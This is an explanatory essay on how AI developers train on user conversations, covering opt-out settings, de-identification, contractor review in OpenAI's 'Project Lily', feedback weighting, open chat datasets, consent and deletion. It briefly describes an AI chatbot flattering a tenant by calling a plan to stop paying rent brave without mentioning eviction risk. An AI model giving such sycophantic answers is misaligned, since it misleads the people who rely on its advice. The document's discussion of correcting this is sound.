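According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), conversations with Google's Gemini also go into training, and users can delete past chats or change their settings. Constantin (2026) noted in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

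For ChatGPT users who opt out of training, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only to exclude new conversations, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) confirms that the setting isn't retroactive. To withdraw older chats, users also have to delete them. If Claude users allow training, Anthropic may keep their data for up to five years with identifying details removed. Adding even one question to an old chat can bring it under this policy.

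If the tenant opts out and then types a detailed correction, OpenAI normally can't train on it. But under the exception for ratings, if the tenant also presses the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may use the entire conversation, including the correction. Someone who wanted to report one bad answer might not expect to release everything they had written earlier in the conversation.

Other exceptions are narrower. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models that help enforce its rules. OpenAI may likewise use sessions in its Daybreak security programme to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, even after an opt-out. OpenAI also has separate controls for voice chats and for the files and the rest of the environment its coding tool works in.

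Business accounts follow different rules. By default, OpenAI (2026) doesn't train on data from its business, education and healthcare products or its API, though customers can choose to share some data. Anthropic may train on a commercial customer's chats if the customer sends feedback through the rating buttons or otherwise allows it.

### Taking out the person and keeping the correction

Both companies try to remove personal information before training, though OpenAI promises only to reduce the amount. It uses a model called Privacy Filter. Constantin points out that OpenAI warns on the model's page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited.

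Removing too much personal information can make feedback useless. Suppose a user writes, "No, her name is Katharine, not Katherine." If a filter replaces both names with the word NAME, the correction becomes "No, her name is NAME, not NAME", and nobody can learn from it. The same filter would leave a complaint about the format of an answer unchanged.

Removing names and email addresses from a conversation may not make the user anonymous. In a hypothetical city of 500,000 people where one in 2,000 teaches chemistry, there are 250 chemistry teachers. If one in 50 people has twins and the two traits are unrelated, about five of those teachers have twins. One more detail, such as a landlord who ignores emails about a broken boiler, could identify the user to somebody who knows the neighbourhood.

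Some useful context never reaches the training data. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies it into the chat. If a user complains that Claude misread a contract stored there, the record may contain the complaint and the wrong answer but not the contract. Anthropic also doesn't combine rated conversations with the same user's other chats. This protects the user, but if the tenant mentioned the three earlier emails in a different chat, the rated conversation won't show why the tenant wanted a firmer tone.

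### Project Lily

Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for work in which contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed the project on the news site 404 Media in September, using leaked documents and prompts from real users. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and criticise replies, and they sometimes saw the whole conversation. The documents show that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

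When a contractor reviews a user's conversation, the development feedback comes from the contractor instead of the user. Suppose a tenant asks whether to stop paying rent, and ChatGPT calls this a brave decision without mentioning the risk of eviction. The tenant might be delighted and press thumbs-up, but a contractor who reads the exchange can mark the answer down for flattery. Training then uses the contractor's judgement of the tenant's conversation.

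Like other outside raters, the contractor has no reason to reward flattery. This contractor can also see more of the exchange than InstructGPT's contractors could. If the tenant complained that the draft was too meek, the contractor can read the complaint and check whether the next draft dealt with it. But the contractor can also overrule a tenant who had good reasons for wanting an unusual answer.

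Contractors can't see usernames, but Constantin reports that a summary of the user's memories appears above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. A contractor could learn from such a summary that this is the tenant's fourth email, but the summary could also make the tenant easier to identify.

Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, found that about 65% of stored memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Garimella also examined each person's memories together, because harmless facts can identify someone in combination. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zafar, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and describes the process of creating them as opaque.

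OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. When 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after publication. OpenAI currently says on its consumer data page that authorised staff and service providers may read chats to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It also asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review.

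Users may not know that people review their conversations, even if a help page says so. Somebody who works with the prompts told Cox they didn't think users would imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review. According to Constantin, the review covers users who have turned on the training setting, and Anthropic removes account identifiers first.

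European law may require more than a help page. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient couldn't identify them. The case wasn't about OpenAI, but on Constantin's reading, the company would have to tell users about the contractors even if it removed usernames.

### Who is in the data?

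These rules leave most business use out of the training data. A student's request for a funnier birthday poem on a free account may help train later models, but a company lawyer's correction to a clause on a business account normally won't. Some professional work is still included, because the consumer rules cover programmers who use Claude Code with a personal plan, and employees sometimes use their own accounts for work.

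eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* describes contractors uploading real documents, spreadsheets and code from their jobs so that OpenAI can measure how well models do the same tasks. These uploads cover some kinds of work missing from chats, but they don't show how an employee would react to a model's answer during a busy workday.

People who opt out probably also differ from those who don't. Someone who discusses patients, legal disputes or their own health has more reason to opt out than someone who asks for recipes. Dissatisfied users may leave without giving feedback. If they don't return, the company collects more and more of its feedback from people who liked the product enough to stay.

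Even among those who give feedback, some count for far more than others. Suppose 5% of users supply half of it:

| | Frequent contributors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 950 |
| Feedback messages per user | 19 | 1 |
| Total messages | 950 | 950 |
| Share who want shorter answers | 80% | 30% |

If every message has equal weight, the share in favour of shorter answers is

(950 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.3) / 1,900 = 55%

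If every user has equal weight, it is

(50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 32.5%

The same feedback would therefore lead a developer to shorten the answers under one method and leave them alone under the other. Counting messages also makes the evidence about users' tastes weaker than it looks. If each person's messages all express the same taste, the standard formula for the effective number of users is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

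1,900² / (950 × 1² + 50 × 19²) = 190

The 1,900 messages then give an estimate no more precise than one from 190 users with equal weight.

Giving frequent users more weight can be better than weighting every user equally, because they make more requests and a developer may care more about the typical request than the typical person. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of use, because some people are more likely to complain. If the 50 frequent contributors made only 10% of all requests, weighting by requests would put support for shorter answers at 35%, close to the result when every user has equal weight. Weighting also can't add the views of people who gave no feedback or whose conversations the company isn't allowed to use.

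Outsiders can't check how the companies handle any of this. Stanford CRFM scored OpenAI zero on disclosing which products supplied usage data for o3 and o4-mini, and zero on disclosing how it notified those products' users. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford, told ABC News that there was "very little transparency" about how companies clean conversations before training.

### Conversations that anyone can study

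Academic researchers can't normally use the companies' private records, so they rely on conversations that people have agreed to make public. WildChat gave free access to ChatGPT to users who consented to the release of their chats. ShareLM, from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, combines existing open collections and adds a browser extension that lets people donate their own conversations. Donors can rate answers and delete a chat before it leaves their computer, which gives them more control than a single setting for all their chats.

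But neither group represents users in general. People who knew that strangers could read their chats may have avoided private subjects, and few users install an extension to help researchers. The tenant might share a question about whether water is wet, but not the dispute with the landlord.

The open collections are also old for this field. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M began gathering conversations in 2023, and researchers were still using them in 2026 because each new collection needs consent, cleaning and a free or popular service to attract users. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, trained recent models on users' reactions to answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

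It is hard to predict from academic results, which use conversations with older models, how much a company would gain from fresh data. The published gains may be too low, because a developer learns little about the faults of Claude Fable 5.2 from a complaint about GPT-3.5's arithmetic. They may also be too high, because older models made more obvious mistakes, which users could more easily notice and explain.

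### Consent and representativeness

The best argument for training on conversations is still that users bring problems a developer wouldn't think to invent. Users also gain from sharing their conversations, since each benefits from corrections others have made.

But the tenant's consent doesn't cover everyone mentioned in the conversation. The tenant may have described the landlord's conduct and the newborn's health, and the landlord never agreed to OpenAI's terms. A user may also allow training because they expect only a computer to process their words, and would refuse if they knew a contractor might read them.

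Getting clear consent tends to conflict with getting a representative sample of users. A setting that is on by default brings in a wide range of people, partly because many of them never look at it, which also makes their consent weak. Asking everyone to opt in would give a developer clearer consent, but from a smaller and more unusual group. If users were plainly told about human readers when they chose, their choice would settle most of the question of whether their conversations can be used for training.

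### Taking a correction back

A user who changes their mind can delete a conversation, but may be too late to remove it from the company's data. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes a deleted conversation within 30 days unless it has to keep the data or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. De-identification helps hide the user's identity from people who read the conversation, but it can also prevent the user from deleting it, because the company may have no way to find a record that is no longer linked to an account.

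Deleting the record also doesn't change the trained weights. Training on "Mention that this is my fourth email" makes tiny changes to a vast number of weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so the developer can't look up the tenant's contribution and subtract it. The sure way to remove it is to go back to a version of the model from before that training and redo the training from there without the conversation, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

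A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the conversations into, say, 20 groups, training a separate adapter on each and combining their predictions. One deletion then requires retraining only one adapter. But if 20 people in randomly chosen groups ask for deletion, they will affect about 13 of the 20 adapters on average, so most of the benefit disappears unless the developer handles requests in batches. Each adapter also learns from only a twentieth of the data.

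How much this matters depends on what the model learned. If thousands of people have asked for bare YES-or-NO answers, removing one person's complaint would hardly change the model, and that person loses little if it stays. A rare personal detail matters more, because the model might repeat it and could have learned it only from that person's conversation. Such details also do the least to improve answers for other people, so a developer has good reason to remove them before training, while removal is still possible.
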